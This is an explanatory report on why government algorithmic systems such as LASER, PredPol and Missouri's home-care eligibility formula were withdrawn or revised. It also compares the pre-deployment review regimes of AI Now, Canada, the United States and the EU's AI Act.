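The factors total 147, an average of more than two per system. Of the 31 systems that authorities stopped after implementation, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. Of the 19 cases classed as "legal action", nine were city councils passing bans and only ten were legal challenges to a system, eight of which had succeeded.

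In Illinois, several factors combined to end the use of a predictive system. In 2015 the state's child welfare department began using Rapid Safety Feedback, which scored reports of abuse from 1 to 100. Within two years the software gave 369 children under nine a "100 percent chance of death or serious injury", yet it failed to predict two deaths that became public controversies. Alerts overwhelmed caseworkers, the *Chicago Tribune* investigated, and state investigators found that the department had mishandled the award of the contract. In December 2017 a new director declined to renew it. The contract's end made the software easy to drop, as Collingridge would have recommended.

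In other cases the cause is less clear. Police in Durham, England, confirmed in September 2020 that they had dropped a tool for predicting reoffending, but Redden and colleagues could not find out why. New Zealand police gave up a trial of Clearview because it found too few matches, and the public learned of it only afterwards. Redden and colleagues say they often couldn't establish how much media coverage had influenced a decision.

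### Six phases of a campaign

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, including chatbots and other private products. They found cases through incident databases, experts and web searches, and chose those with enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline. Twenty-four of the algorithms had been withdrawn, some only in part. PredPol, a policing program, counts as withdrawn because some cities dropped it, though others kept it.

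Johnson and colleagues divide the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing altogether.

| Phase | What happens | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Outsiders learn that the system exists or causes harm | Owners often give no notice until it is in use |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence about its results and design | They can't run cases through it, and may not know what data it uses |
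| Dissemination | Critics publicise what they have found | Many owners respond only once the criticism is widely visible |
| Dialogue | The owner answers, in court, in meetings or in public | Owners delay, discredit critics or deal with complaints privately |
| Decision | The owner, a court or a legislature keeps, repairs or ends the system | Other work may depend on it, and a repair may not address the main objection |
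| Death | The owner switches it off and deals with its effects | Past decisions usually stand, and the vendor can sell it elsewhere |

Critics sometimes get around the barriers to diagnosis by collecting their own data. Missouri published a proposed home-care algorithm for comment. Legal aid groups and outside researchers then worked with home-care nurses, who filled in assessments to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients. They found that a large group of patients would lose a lot of care, and that the algorithm contained logical errors. They could do this because Missouri had published the algorithm, whereas claimants in Idaho had to sue to obtain their state's.

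Owners chose to make most of the withdrawals themselves. Those forced by courts or regulators took much longer, often several years. This is partly because legal procedure is slow, and partly because people tend to sue owners who have already refused to give way. Benefits systems are also hard to replace. When a court ruled against Arkansas's home-care algorithm, officials had to hurry to design another way to allocate care.

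Johnson and colleagues say that banning a kind of algorithm with a new law takes far less time than challenging one under existing law. This may be true once legislators take up the matter, but Redden and colleagues found that the council bans in their collection followed years of campaigning.

Consumer products were withdrawn fastest. The US National Eating Disorders Association shut down a chatbot two days after an activist's screenshots of its harmful diet advice went viral. Anyone could use the chatbot and publish its replies, whereas people scored by a government agency often don't know they have a score.

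### Los Angeles: LASER and PredPol

The Los Angeles police used two predictive programs. PredPol marked small areas where it predicted car theft or theft from cars over the next 12 hours, and officers drove through them when they had time. LASER, aimed at gun violence, selected both places and people, and labelled the people "chronic offenders".

The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes how LASER scored people from 2017. A person received five points for being a gang member, for being on parole or probation, for each arrest for violent crime in the past two years, and for each incident involving a gun, plus one point for each "quality police contact". A gang member on probation with one recent arrest for violent crime and three contacts would score 18. Each police area was supposed to list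 the 12 people with the most points and circulate bulletins about them. The instructions didn't explain how to treat arrests that never led to a conviction.

Many areas ignored the formula. Of the eight that the inspectors visited, five took informal suggestions from officers and two didn't use points at all. The database listed 637 people in August 2018, and 112 of them had no points. Where the records gave details, 44 per cent of people had at most one arrest for violent crime. Only four of the eight areas sent letters telling people they were on the list. The inspectors found just one complaint that appeared to arise from someone's selection, but this is weak evidence that people were content, since many had no way of knowing they had been selected.

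The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group, had campaigned against the programs for years. It sued for public records, organised protests and questioned officials at weekly meetings of the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department. In May 2018 it published a critical report and asked the inspector general to investigate, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The commission ordered a review that August. The department suspended the list of chronic offenders the same month, but the public didn't learn of this until the following spring.

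The review, published in March 2019, couldn't establish whether either program reduced crime. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5 per cent in LASER's zones and 4 per cent outside them. The department had measured police presence so badly that up to a third of the hours it recorded in LASER zones came from cars parked at police stations. About 74 per cent of visits to PredPol's locations lasted less than a minute.

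Some evidence favoured the programs. A published experiment found that patrols guided by PredPol reduced expected crime by 7.4 per cent, twice the reduction when analysts chose the locations. A related study found no significant change in the share of arrests that involved minorities. For LASER, a research firm reported that homicides in the first area to use it fell from 36 to 16 in a year, but the firm had helped design LASER and received about $413,000 from its funding.

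In April 2019 the department announced that it was ending LASER because the data was inconsistent. It used PredPol for another year. In October 2019 the commission's president asked the inspector general to keep checking that PredPol didn't disproportionately affect particular communities, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. The newspaper had also revealed that a commissioner's non-profit accepted $7,500 from the company in 2014, when the company was trying to expand its work with the police. The commissioner had not disclosed the donation at earlier meetings, and said she had accepted it at the mayor's request.

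When the police dropped PredPol in April 2020, their chief blamed the financial effects of the pandemic, while the coalition credited its own campaign. The chief's explanation is a little odd, because the LAPD Office of the Inspector General had reported a year earlier that the department got the software free, though there were some related costs and the terms may have changed since. The campaign clearly secured the review, but its effect on the final decision is harder to judge. The department did not stop using data to direct its officers, as it had already said it would move to "precision policing", which combines intensive crime analysis with work in neighbourhoods.

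### Pittsburgh's pilot, and a campaign still under way

In February 2017, Pittsburgh began working with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to test a program that predicted crime hotspots. Residents had no notice of it until the researchers published a paper in October 2018. Students at the university then requested public records, which showed that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it was policing.

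The campaign grew after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020. The students formed a coalition, held online teach-ins and collected about 3,600 signatures. In June the city stated that the pilot "has ended", but it is unclear from that statement whether the petition was the reason. In September the council banned the city from obtaining or using predictive policing or facial recognition technology.

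The students had to persuade elected politicians at a time when police reform was a national issue, while the Los Angeles campaigners faced an appointed board and a department that had used its programs for years. Pittsburgh's ban was also broader than the Los Angeles decisions, because it covered similar products as well as the one the city had tested.

The campaign against Australia's aged care tool has so far achieved much less, although its critics know more about the system than the students first knew about theirs. The campaign has won a priority pathway for one group of patients, but only the government or parliament can let assessors override the algorithm.

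### Two fast withdrawals

In 2020, when the pandemic stopped normal exams in England, exam boards used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had given their students. Students protested against the results, and a week later the boards replaced them with the teachers' grades.

For four years, Oregon's Department of Human Services piloted a tool that helped staff screen reports of child abuse. In April 2022, the Associated Press published an investigation reporting that tools of this kind could worsen racial disparities. US Senator Ron Wyden asked the department about bias, and two weeks after the article the department decided to stop using the tool.

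The exam algorithm had almost everything that makes a quick withdrawal likely. Students could see their own grades and compare them with what their teachers expected. Thousands received disappointing grades at once, so they could protest together. The boards also already had the teachers' grades, which they could use instead without assessing anyone again.

Oregon's families had none of the students' advantages, because the scores were used inside an office and the families couldn't see them. The press and a senator acted in their place. The department probably also found the tool easy to give up, because its staff could screen reports without it.

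But neither visible harm to many people nor a ready substitute is enough on its own to get a system stopped quickly. Under Robodebt, the government sent letters to hundreds of thousands of people, yet the scheme lasted for years because checking debts by hand would have wiped out the savings the government had promised. Los Angeles could have gone back to ordinary patrols at any time, but few residents could tell whether an algorithm had sent a police car down their street.

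### How long the systems ran

| System | Time in use | From exposure to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | 1 week | 1 week after results |
| Oregon's screening tool | About 4 years | 2 weeks from the press report to the decision |
| Pittsburgh's pilot | Up to 40 months | Up to 20 months after the researchers' paper |
| LASER | 7 years 7 months | 11 months after the coalition's report |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | About 9 years | 23 months after the coalition's report |

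PredPol's time in use runs from 2011, the inspector general's date for its first use. Redden and colleagues give 2009.

Except for the exam algorithm, each of these systems had been running for at least half its total time in use before the exposure that led to its withdrawal. In Oregon, faster decisions by the department would have ended the system's use at most two weeks sooner, while earlier public knowledge could have ended it years sooner. This is a good argument for registers, if they list the systems people are likely to object to. Los Angeles is a weaker example, because the coalition had been campaigning long before its 2018 report.

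In the earlier model, which used invented figures, review was worthwhile if a harmful system would otherwise run for more than 16 months. Four of these five systems ran for longer than that. But all five are well-known cases, so their average time in use could be too high or too low for harmful systems in general. Researchers would probably never hear of a system that an agency quietly dropped after a month. The table also leaves out harmful systems that are still running, and some of those may last longer than any it includes. A system may also have been harmful for only part of the time it was in use.

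Both collections have the same problem on a larger scale, because the researchers relied on publicised cases and had no count of all the systems in use. The 61 withdrawals would be about half of all harmful systems if there were 120, but about 1 per cent if there were 6,000. The 24 withdrawals out of 40 campaigns aren't a success rate either, since Johnson and colleagues chose the campaigns partly because they were well documented.

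How the researchers searched also affects what appears to have stopped the systems. Searching the news for cancelled systems will turn up many that journalists helped to stop, and will miss those that an official ended after reading an internal report. The two collections also share several cases, including SyRI, Pittsburgh and Los Angeles, so they can't independently confirm each other's results.

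### What remains after withdrawal

Johnson and colleagues found that most owners didn't reconsider a system's past decisions after stopping it. They know of no closed child welfare investigations that were reopened, for example. But the exam boards reissued every grade, and Idaho restored earlier care budgets under a settlement. Most owners paid no compensation.

An agency can correct past decisions more easily when it knows what the system changed. An exam board can replace one grade with another, but a child welfare department would have to work out which investigations its staff would not have opened without the score. The department may never find out if staff didn't record their own judgement before seeing the score.

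Data can also outlast the program that collected it. In Los Angeles, officers had marked 403 of the 637 people in the chronic offender database "inactive" by changing a tick box, which left their entries in place. The department often hadn't recorded when someone became active or inactive. Records of stops made under LASER may stay in ordinary police files, where a later program could count them as evidence of risk.

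Vendors can take a rejected product to other customers. When Palo Alto and other cities dropped PredPol, the company still had contracts with dozens more, many of them previously undisclosed. It later renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's technology and still maintains versions of the policing algorithms.

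Ideas and staff also move from cancelled projects to new ones. In 2015 a New Zealand minister halted a plan to score young children for their risk of abuse, after researchers objected that it would produce too many false alarms and single out poor families. Some of the plan's developers later built Allegheny County's screening tool, which Oregon used as a model for its own. The later tools may have avoided some of the New Zealand plan's faults, so their shared history doesn't prove that they were equally bad. But an agency considering such a tool could ask why others rejected its predecessors, and Redden and colleagues recommend requiring the agency to answer that question publicly before it starts.

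## How review before deployment is meant to work

Requiring an agency to explain publicly why others had dropped similar software would be a small form of pre-deployment review. A 2018 proposal from the AI Now Institute, a Canadian directive, a US federal memorandum and the EU's AI Act set out fuller versions. All four leave the assessment to the body that wants the system. They differ in who else sees the result, who can object, and whether anyone outside that body can reject the system.

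### The AI Now proposal

Reisman and colleagues drew heavily on the environmental impact statement. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency planning a highway, for example, must first study how the road would affect the "quality of the human environment". They credit these statements with making agencies take the environment more seriously and informing the public about complicated science, but accept that the statements haven't solved environmental problems.

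The review process is meant to start before an agency commits to a system, however the agency obtains it. Police in New York and Los Angeles bought surveillance technology with money from local police foundations, and Seattle's police got a drone through a federal grant. A review tied to ordinary purchasing could have missed all of these acquisitions.

The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system and describes the one it is planning, including its purpose, reach and timetable. It assesses the system for errors, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it would address these problems. It also explains how outside researchers can examine the system. The public can then comment. If Mrs Doyle's agency had followed this process, a dementia charity could have asked, before anyone lost hours, how the formula treated people with dementia.

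If the agency doesn't fix the problems people raise, those people can take the agency to an oversight body or a court. They might argue that it hid a system, let a vendor claim too much as a trade secret, or overlooked an important harm in its assessment. The agency also has to renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, and people can comment on and challenge it again each time. If little has changed, a short update is enough.

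This right to challenge goes further than the environmental model. American courts can reject an inadequate environmental statement, but the statute doesn't stop an agency from going ahead with a harmful project once it has studied the harm properly. Reisman and colleagues want the public to be able to prevent the use of a system that "fails to benefit affected communities". A court would find that standard hard to apply. A new formula might give more hours to people with physical disabilities and fewer to people with dementia. Judges are reluctant to rule on whether a formula is good enough, as the Houston teachers found. A court could much more easily decide whether the agency had published an assessment and answered the main objections.

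Public comment is meant partly to catch harm to marginalised groups that officials can overlook. In Corpus Christi, Texas, an environmental assessment failed to anticipate that a new highway would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents later won a multi-million-dollar settlement. Reisman and colleagues use the case to argue for consulting communities. But federal environmental reviews already invite public comment, so the case also suggests that comment may not be enough.

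Outside researchers would normally get access only once the system was running, for example within six months. They could ask for an earlier review if the agency's own assessment looked inadequate. The most independent review might therefore come after people had started to lose care. Reisman and colleagues also worry that governments will expect researchers and communities to do this work for free, and suggest paying outside auditors or funding a government-wide oversight body to support them.

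### How Canada scores a system

Since 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before putting a system into production. The directive covers simple rules as well as machine learning. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also applies when the software only supports a decision and an official has the final say. A Canadian department would therefore have had to assess something like Robodebt's income averaging, which the American and European definitions of AI leave out.

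The assessment is a scored online questionnaire. The current version, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (last updated in May 2026), has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the measures officials have taken to reduce the risk. Officials complete it at the start of the design phase, and again before launch to check that the answers match the system they built.

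| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Safeguards for data, fair procedure and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum, the tool takes 15 per cent off the raw impact score. Otherwise it takes off nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level:

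- Level I, little or no impact: up to 25 per cent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 per cent or more

Suppose a department plans software to help decide who gets a disability benefit, and the software's raw impact score is 90. The table shows the result with 61 and 62 mitigation points.

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
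|---|---|---|
| Share of the 77 available | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Deduction from the raw score | None | 13.5 |
| Final score | 90 | 76.5 |
| Final score as a share of 169 | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Impact level | III | II |

One extra point moves the system down a level, but the 15 points above 62 make no further difference. The deduction also matters only for systems near the bottom of a level. For example, a system drops from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is between about 51 and 59 per cent of the maximum.

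The scoring has some odd effects. A system with every available point for impact would have only 52 out of 169, or 31 per cent, which is Level II unless it also scores highly elsewhere. A department could score nothing for consultation and still get 67 of the 77 mitigation points, comfortably enough for the deduction. Officials who don't know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about, but for risk questions it means that a department that hasn't studied its system's effects could end up with a lower impact level than one that has.

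### What each Canadian level requires

The next table lists the main duties in the April 2023 version of the directive. A deputy head is the most senior official in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees government spending and administration.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
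| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Reasons for a refusal | General explanation online | Explanation to the person | Explanation to the person | Explanation to the person |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion |
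| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Under these rules, the extra mitigation point in the example would let the software decide disability claims alone and remove the need for the deputy head's approval. This makes some sense, because a department with good data, clear records and a working appeal process has less need for other safeguards. But the department scores itself, and has to produce evidence for its answers only if asked.

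The deduction also makes approval by ministers rare. A department with enough mitigation points would need a raw score of about 150 out of 169 to reach Level IV.

Expert review is the main independent check. The department chooses the experts, who can come from universities, other parts of government, non-governmental organisations or private contractors. It must publish their review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch. In the 2023 version, a department could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including people from affected groups "where possible". The directive gives the experts no power to block a system. A department would find it awkward to ignore a critical review it had published in full, but it could more easily soften the criticism in a summary.

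Members of the public can read the assessment, but the directive gives them no comment period and no right to challenge it. They can appeal only decisions about themselves, through whatever procedure already exists.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), shows what officials had in mind, though the final duties may differ from it:

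- People would get a notice even at Level I, and an assistant deputy minister would have to approve systems at Levels I and II.
- Officials would be able to override the software at every level.
- Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and use them to correct problems.
- Experts would review the impact assessment as well as the system, and publishing in a journal would no longer be an alternative.
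- Departments would send the Treasury Board Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair and effective before launch.

Under this draft, an assessor who kept overriding a care formula for people with dementia would leave a record. Someone in the department would have to read it, but they would not need to wait for a family to appeal.

### The US memorandum

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current rules for American federal agencies' use of AI. Russell Vought issued the memorandum, which officials usually call M-25-21, as director of the Office of Management and Budget. It doesn't cover national security systems or software that only follows rules written by people, though even a simple statistical model can count as AI. Intelligence agencies are exempt from its safeguards for high-impact AI.

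The safeguards apply only to AI that meets the "principal basis" test for high-impact systems. Vought lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including allocating care under public insurance, detecting benefit fraud and forecasting crime. But the presumption depends on the same test, so an agency can avoid it by arguing that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision. Vought does state that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. This makes it harder to argue that an official's signature keeps a system from being high-impact, as the federal personnel office came close to doing in its 2026 memo on hiring.

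| Minimum practice | What the agency must do | Where it has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for the results it expects in real use, and plan how to reduce risks | If it can't see the code or data, it can send test data to the vendor and accept the results |
| Impact assessment | Complete it before deployment and update it periodically | The independent reviewer works for the same agency |
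| Monitoring | Look for harm, unexpected events and changes in the system or its use | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the AI | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight that suits the use | A fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Public feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | "Where appropriate" |

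The impact assessment must compare the AI's expected benefits with the agency's existing process, and describe the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer who took no part in developing the system then comments on the assessment. The comments go to an official who signs to accept the risk, and that official can disagree with them.

Vought wants agencies to give this job to officials at the lowest appropriate level, preferably those responsible for what the AI is supposed to achieve. These officials will understand the programme better than a distant committee, but they also have the most to gain from a launch. The agency's chief AI officer may have a similar interest, because that role involves promoting AI as well as overseeing its risks.

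The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if following it would make people less safe overall, weaken their rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must explain the waiver in writing, tell Vought's office within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency generally has to publish a summary. These conditions make a waiver easier to trace than a decision that the system is not high-impact. However, the words "unacceptable" and "critical" leave a lot to the agency's judgement.

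Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are of "limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer has approved them. The memorandum doesn't set a maximum number of people or months. Agencies should still apply those practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. A benefits claimant can still lose money in a pilot before the agency has completed an impact assessment. Canada's 2024 draft was stricter, treating a test as production if its results affected real clients.

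Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. This is the memorandum's strongest rule, but agencies apply it to themselves. Vought's office can ask for their records, but the public can't enforce the rule because the memorandum creates no rights for anyone outside government. Someone harmed by a system without an impact assessment would have to sue under another law.

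The memorandum replaced one that the Biden administration issued in March 2024, which already required testing, impact assessments and monitoring. The earlier memorandum also required agencies using "rights-impacting" AI to tell people when its use led to a decision against them, and to let them choose a human alternative where practicable. Neither duty is among the 2025 minimum practices. Losing the notice requirement probably matters more, because the right to appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know that AI was involved.

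### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of many high-risk AI systems. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt.

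The organisation must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm the system could do to them. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, and need not repeat work it has already done for a data protection impact assessment.

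It then sends the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 doesn't require it to wait for a reply or get approval before using the system, though the regulator may act later under other parts of the Act. Public authorities outside policing, migration and border control must also enter a summary of the assessment in the EU's database of high-risk systems. The Act's preamble suggests involving affected groups and independent experts in the assessment, but this is optional.

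In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, after industry raised concerns and governments had trouble preparing to apply it, according to Littler Mendelson's *Employers Set To Benefit From Proposed Changes To EU AI Act* (2025). The 2026 amendment postponed the assessment and the other main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European benefits agency can start using a high-risk system without the assessment, though it may still have to assess the risks to personal data.

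### The case for lighter rules

Governments give reasons for keeping these reviews light. Vought argues that unnecessary requirements slow down AI that could improve public services and save taxpayers money, and wants safeguards proportionate to the risk. Canada's four levels follow a similar principle. A department shouldn't need two outside experts to approve a tool that sorts routine applications for quick approval.

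The argument from speed is good when the existing service is slow or unfair. A person who waits eight months for a disability decision is also being harmed, and software that cuts the wait to one month may be worth having even if it makes some mistakes. Vought therefore requires agencies to consider the effects of not using the AI. But an agency can usually estimate the time it expects to save, and may have no estimate of how many people the system will wrongly refuse, so the comparison is likely to favor using the AI.

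A government can also speed up reviews without weakening them. In the invented figures used earlier, the three-month delay accounted for $2.7 million of the $3.2 million cost. If the agency doubled its spending on the review to $1 million and finished in one month, the total would fall to $1.9 million. Hiring more reviewers, or starting the review while the agency is still negotiating the contract, may be a better response to complaints about delay than removing a test.

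Reviewers can also save time by assessing similar systems together. Vought encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, and Article 27 allows something comparable. This makes sense when several offices use the same document-sorting tool. It is riskier with facial recognition, because the same software could check travellers at an airport desk or scan a crowd at a protest.

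### Who can object, and who can refuse

If all four designs covered Mrs Doyle's care formula, the AI Now process would give her and her supporters the most influence, because they could object before launch and take the agency to court. In Canada she could read the assessment and at least a summary of any expert review. An American agency would have to list the formula in its inventory but wouldn't have to publish the assessment. In the EU she might find a summary in the database.

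Neither the American memorandum nor Article 27 requires an agency to get outside permission. Canada's 2023 rules come closest to an outside veto, since a Level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval. But approval by ministers is a limited protection. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt based on a misleading description, and ministers who are counting on the savings may not examine a proposal closely.

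The Canadian column in the table uses the 2023 directive for approval and expert review.

| | AI Now proposal | Canada | US memorandum | EU Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Full assessment, before the agency commits to the system | Assessment, and the expert review or a summary, before launch | Inventory entries and summaries of waivers, but not the assessment | Summary in a database, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control |
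| Independence | Agency assesses itself; outside researchers normally get access after launch | Department assesses itself; outside experts from Level II | Agency assesses itself; reviewer from the same agency | Organisation assesses itself; no reviewer required |
| Public participation | Comment period and right to challenge | Consultation earns points, but there is no comment period | Feedback "where appropriate" | Optional |
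| Power to block | Oversight body or court | Deputy head at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV | Agency official who accepts the risk; agency must stop non-compliant uses | No outside approval needed; regulator receives the results |
| Reassessment | Regularly, perhaps every two years, with a short update if little has changed | On a schedule, and when the system's functions or scope change | Periodically, and after significant modifications | When the organisation considers that the information is out of date |

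## What reviews before deployment have found, changed or missed

In December 2018, Missouri's health department, which none of these four schemes covered, published a draft formula for deciding who could get home care through Medicaid. Lawyers and researchers tested the draft before it affected anyone, and the department rewrote it. When a later version took full effect in 2024, thousands of people still risked losing care, but far fewer than under the draft.

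### Missouri: three versions of one formula

In 2017 Missouri's legislators raised the score a person needed to qualify for home care from 21 points to 24 to reduce spending. The department worried that people who should have kept their care were losing it, and hired Go Long Consulting to design a new scoring method. *Calculated Need*, by Osman, Paul and Weil, describes how the department then published the consultants' draft, which is unusual. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) reports that requests to all 50 states for records of such formulas produced only three, in addition to two that agencies had already released.

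Critics could read Missouri's draft eligibility rules, but the rules were too complex for them to tell how many people would lose care. The version now in use takes the answers to 39 of more than 250 assessment questions, groups them into 12 categories and converts them into points through a series of if/then rules, according to Legal Services of Eastern Missouri and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Toolkit for Providers and Participants to Understand Missouri’s New Eligibility Process* (2024). To estimate the draft's effect, legal aid lawyers and Upturn, the non-profit that employs Osman and colleagues, applied it to nurses' assessments of about 1,200 patients. They found that it would have disqualified as many as 66 per cent of those then eligible.

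| Version | Who estimated the effect | Eligible people who would lose eligibility | Same share of 68,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, December 2018 | Legal aid lawyers and Upturn | Up to 66% | 44,900 |
| Version 2.2, tested by January 2020 | Mercer, a consultancy the state hired | 19% | 12,900 |
| Version 2.3, in full use from October 2024 | The state, without an audit | 8–9% | 5,400–6,100 |

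The last column is based on the programme's size in 2024 and is only a guide to scale. If the 1,200 patients had been a random sample, chance could have moved the 66 per cent by about 3 percentage points either way. The patients had to agree to take part, so they may not have been typical, but only a very unusual sample would make a small cut look that large.

Osman and colleagues report that the result surprised the department, which hadn't meant to cut so many people. The department hired Mercer after the advocates shared their finding, and revised the formula again after Mercer's test. Someone would probably have noticed such a large error soon after launch, but might not have been able to stop it quickly. Arkansas's algorithm cut hours for nearly half the people on its programme and still ran for about two years.

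From October 2021, the department scored people with both the new formula and the old 1982 criteria, and anyone who passed either test qualified. Nobody could lose care because of the new formula, and advocates could see which of their clients would fail it. KBIA's *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care under new eligibility* (2024) reports that 7,708 people who would have failed the old test got care this way.

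The department dropped the old criteria on 1 October 2024. Its spokesperson said 7,818 people were at risk of losing services over the next year. That is about 11 per cent of people in the programme, somewhat more than the state's estimate, though the two figures may not count the same people. Johnson and colleagues mention Missouri when they argue that early public notice has led some owners to abandon an algorithm before it did harm. The department did abandon its first draft, but a revised version took full effect four months after their paper appeared.

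The department reported no test of the final version, and some of its rules look hard to defend. A person who should have weekly physical therapy but missed it in the week before the assessment may get no points for it. The state's nursing home assessment, which applies the same regulations, would give that person three points. Legal aid lawyers identified a 70-year-old woman who weighed less than 100 pounds, had survived a stroke and received 40 hours of help a week. They expected her to lose all of it at her next review.

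Jennifer Gundy, who runs a centre that supports 370 home-care clients, expected 18 per cent of them to lose their eligibility. She told reporters that advocates could now only wait until enough people had been hurt or had "really bad health problems" to bring a class action. The review had spared many people, but those it missed had to rely on appeals and lawsuits.

### Washington, DC: objections without numbers

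Critics of a similar formula in Washington, DC, had much less success. The city introduced the formula in 2018, and lawyers for older and disabled people commented on the proposed rule in 2019. They objected that the assessment covered only the previous three days, while the old one had covered seven. They also said the formula failed to account for dementia. It used none of the questions in the assessment's section on cognition.

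The agency replied that a shorter period made recall errors less likely, and that questions about communication and behaviour picked up many symptoms of dementia. It also refused to put the assessment online, citing the publisher's copyright, although anyone could buy a copy for $71.95.

By 2021 more than 300 older people had appealed against cuts to their care, according to The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021). A lawyer who represented some of them said clients had died after losing services.

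The lawyers in Washington made specific and sensible objections, but the agency could answer each with an argument. The estimate that two-thirds of its clients would lose eligibility was much harder for Missouri's department to dismiss. Timing may have mattered as much as the estimate, because Washington was already using its formula. Accepting the criticism would have meant changing a running system and perhaps reopening past decisions.

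### Amsterdam: a fair model that became unfair

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications to check for mistakes or fraud. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* jointly investigated the project and published an account in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, but not nationality or gender. Its developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

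Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation. When the city tested it on old cases, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The city changed how much different cases counted in training, and the gap largely disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, without being better at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project that November.

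The pilot was already a form of deployment, because a flag could lead to a real investigation. The burden of finding the fault therefore fell on some of the applicants. The city could have scored new applications without showing anyone the results, but it would still have had to investigate some applicants to learn whether the flags were right. Choosing them at random would have spread the burden more fairly.

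The city piloted Smart Check despite opposition from an advisory council that included people on benefits. The council questioned the system's accuracy and also whether the city should score applicants at all. The city dropped Smart Check because the pilot's results were poor, so it did not have to answer the second question.

### New Zealand: refusing the test itself

New Zealand's plan to score young children for their risk of abuse, which a minister halted in 2015, had a fairly strong statistical basis. Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2013), in *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment*, built a model from the records of about 58,000 children whose families had received benefits. Among the tenth of children with the highest scores, 47.8 per cent had been officially found to be abused or neglected by the age of five.

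So about 52 of every 100 families with high scores had no such finding. Officials may have missed abuse in some of these families, and the findings may partly reflect how closely officials watch poor families. The model could be useful for offering voluntary help, where a false alarm does little harm, but dangerous for deciding whose home to inspect.

Officials proposed to score newborns and then follow them to see whether the predictions came true, without acting on the scores. Anne Tolley, the social development minister, rejected the proposal and wrote on the briefing paper that these were children, "not lab rats".

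Her decision complicates the case for running a system silently before launch. The method is scientifically sound, and the children would have been no worse off than if nobody had built the model, but the state would have held a list of babies it believed to be in danger and done nothing with it. An agency can avoid much of this problem by testing a model on old records, as the researchers had done, though Amsterdam's experience shows that a model can behave differently on new cases.

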